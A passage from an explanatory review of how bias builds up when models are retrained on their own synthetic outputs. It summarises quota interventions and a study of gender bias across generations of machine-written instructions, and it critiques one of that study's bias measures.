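#### Adding real data to the quotas

Wyllie and colleagues then mixed real and synthetic data in equal parts. To simulate people leaving when a classifier served them badly, they chose the real examples in proportion to the classifier's predictions. Adding real data greatly slowed the decline and, in the chain of classifiers, left the quotas less to improve.

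Real data changed which quotas worked better for a chain of generators trained on handwritten digits. With real data, quotas for the classifier gave substantially better accuracy and fairness than quotas for the generator. Fairer predictions kept all the groups represented in the real data, which then protected every group from collapse.

These experiments are a deliberately severe test, because all the synthetic data in each round came from the previous round's models. They used equal quotas as a convenient target rather than one that affected communities had chosen, and the researchers don't claim to have achieved justice in any real setting. But the results show that a repeated intervention can help counteract a feedback loop, provided the generator can still produce usable examples of every group.

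### Repeated correction of text

There is much less evidence for language models. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have retrained a language model over many rounds, with text targeting a specific bias added in each round. Feng and colleagues came closest when they trained Qwen3-8B on its own revised answers, but they ran only two rounds, too few to show whether the gains would last.

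Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, followed generated text over three generations without retraining the generator. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write five new ones from each. Repeating this produced 250, then 1,250, then 6,250 instructions. They compared the ordinary process with three alternatives:

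- adding gender-swapped versions, such as pairing a male nurse with a female engineer;
- removing strongly stereotyped instructions;
- adding neutral instructions, to check whether extra data alone made a difference.

In the ordinary process, the share of instructions that an automatic measure classified as biased rose from 8.0% to 10.9% when it started low, and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% when it started high. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model pulls the text towards its natural level of bias, at around 11 to 13%. If so, correcting only the initial instructions would work temporarily, and developers would need to change the model or intervene in every generation. But the share that started high was still well above that range after three generations. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% and from 46.7% to 57.9% for the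 two lower starting points, with no sign of a pull towards the same level.

Gender swaps had the clearest effect on a third measure. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether an instruction was associated with men or women, and measured bias as the difference between the two predicted probabilities. The average bias was 0.018 with swaps and 0.207 without them. Filtering hardly helped, at 0.192, and neutral instructions didn't help, at 0.219.

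This is doubtful evidence of fairness. Swaps give the classifier equal amounts of male and female text by design, so a difference near zero may only confirm that the text is balanced. Also, without swaps, the measure was lowest (0.057) for the most biased starting instructions and highest (0.424) for the least biased, the reverse of what a good measure of bias should show. A more informative test would retrain a language model on the swapped text after each generation and measure its decisions about real people.
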